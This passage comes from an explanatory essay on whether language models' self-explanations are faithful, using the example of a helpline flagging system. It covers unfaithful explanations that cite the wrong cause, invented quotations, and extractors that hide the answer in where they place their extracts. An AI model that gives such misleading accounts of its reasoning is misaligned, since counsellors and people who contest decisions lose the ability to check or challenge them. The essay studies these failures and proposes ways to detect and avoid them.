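Explanations of wrong answers mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones in all three tasks. When Patil deleted the contradicting words from the news articles, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 85.4% when randomly chosen words were deleted, so the contradicting words had probably misled it in some cases.

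The pattern may be less informative about explanations than it looks. As Patil describes the scoring, a word contradicts if it counts against the label that the linear classifier predicts. Suppose an article reports the sale of a stadium, the classifier answers "business", and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answers "sport". DeepSeek-R1's explanation will probably mention "stadium", which counts as contradicting because it points away from "business". The pattern could then arise largely because the two models disagree more often when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong. If so, the software could give the reviewer the same warning by showing both models' answers, without analysing the explanation.

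The differences are also too small to decide any single case. For news articles, 15.4% and 24.7% amount to 0.8 and 1.2 words out of five, and Patil doesn't offer a way to detect individual errors. Suppose software attached a warning to 70% of false flags and 50% of true ones. In the invented queue, a reviewer who rejected every flag with a warning would be left with 80 true flags and 294 false ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 14% to 21%, but the reviewer would have turned away half of the people who were correctly flagged. A warning of this quality might reasonably prompt a second look at a flag, but it could not justify rejecting one.

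### Should explanations be judged by their use?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, for three reasons. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one changed answer proves little. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change its answer. And when a tester deletes the words an explanation cites, the model may use general knowledge instead or refuse to answer, so the result doesn't show what it originally relied on.

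Careful testers can address many of these objections. Repeated runs, like those by Matton and colleagues, separate a real effect from random variation. Testers can also measure how often trivial edits change the answer and look for effects larger than that. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial texts by comparing real records. For predictions about clinical trials, *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares the effect of deleting the cited passages with the effect of deleting random ones, to account for the damage that any deletion does. The objections are strong against quick, single-run tests, but they don't show that faithfulness is impossible to test.

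The paper proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A model could present arguments for and against each option and leave the choice to a person, who would evaluate those arguments rather than read them as a report on how the model works.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested something close to this. They gave high-school graduates answers by DeepSeek-R1 to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the participants were unlikely to be able to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each type of explanation and paid them for correct judgements. The published results imply these acceptance rates:

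| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%) as people who saw the full reasoning. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two groups differed in the errors they made. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers least often, which is what a reviewer with many false flags needs. But each percentage comes from fewer than 100 judgements, so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 53%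 to 47%, could be chance.

A different model wrote both kinds of argument, so they could not have been DeepSeek-R1's explanations of its own answers. If they helped, that supports the idea that a text can be useful without describing how the model reached its answer.

Such a text becomes a problem when the screen presents it as the reason for the flag. The counsellor is then owed a true account, because they will use it to decide what to check. Suppose gender produced the flag but the explanation cites the pills. The counsellor confirms that the texter mentioned pills and accepts the flag without questioning its real cause. A parent contesting a child welfare investigation is also owed a true account, since they can't challenge a reason nobody has told them about.

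*From Plausible to Actionable* largely concedes this, describing usefulness as a complement to faithfulness and accepting that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The remaining question is mostly about labelling. An operator could put arguments under a heading such as "Points to check in this chat" and reserve "Why the model flagged this" for explanations that have passed a faithfulness test. This would be more honest, but a busy counsellor may still read anything beside a flag as the reason for it.

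### Classifiers that see only the extracted passages

Another option is to build the model so that the explanation limits what can affect its decision. One component extracts passages from the text, and a classifier predicts from those passages alone, so words outside them cannot influence the classifier directly.

The passages are copied from the text, so they also avoid invented quotations. *SAE-Audit* reports that 16–19% of the quotations in language models' explanations did not appear in the source document.

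*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called FRESH. A first model learns the task from full texts and gives every word an importance score. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or passage, up to a fixed length. A separate classifier then trains only on the extracts. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the separate classifier makes the final prediction.

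The loss of accuracy depended on the task. For film reviews, the best version scored an F1 of 0.94 with 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full text. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with 20% of the text. People judged 92% of film reviews correctly from FRESH's continuous extracts, but they also judged 84% correctly from random passages of the same length. Film reviews repeat their verdict, but a texter may mention a plan only once, and the classifier can't recover that mention if the extractor misses it.

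Some designs train the extractor and classifier together, which is harder. According to *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026), the extractor needs the classifier's guidance to choose good passages, but the classifier needs good passages to learn the task. The paper's solution is to train a small model on the choices of a larger one.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot readily show why the extractor chose a passage or how the classifier used it. In the helpline example, the extractor might read the note that a supervisor considers the texter low risk and therefore pass on only "Today is a bit better". The classifier then answers "low risk", and the screen correctly shows that the classifier saw nothing else, even though the supervisor's opinion decided the result. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call an extractor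 a dominant selector when it makes the decision itself and then picks a passage that will lead the classifier to the same one.

The extract can also carry the answer in a way no reader would notice. An extractor could choose words near the start of a chat for high risk and near the end for low risk, and the classifier could learn to respond to their position. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of this by predicting models' decisions from only the positions of the extracted words. For film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, they correctly predicted 69% of the decisions of an older design that trains both parts together and 54% of FRESH's. This shows that the extracts contained information about the answer that a reader would not see, but it doesn't prove that the classifiers used it, since praise and criticism may tend to appear in different parts of a review.

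Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first decides from the full text, a selector then picks passages as evidence for that decision, and a final step checks that the model reaches the same decision from the passages alone. This keeps the original model's accuracy but supports a more modest claim about how it decided. A counsellor who sees "I gave my pills to my sister" would know that those words are enough to produce the flag, but not whether the model ignored the rest of the chat or treated the words as a precaution.
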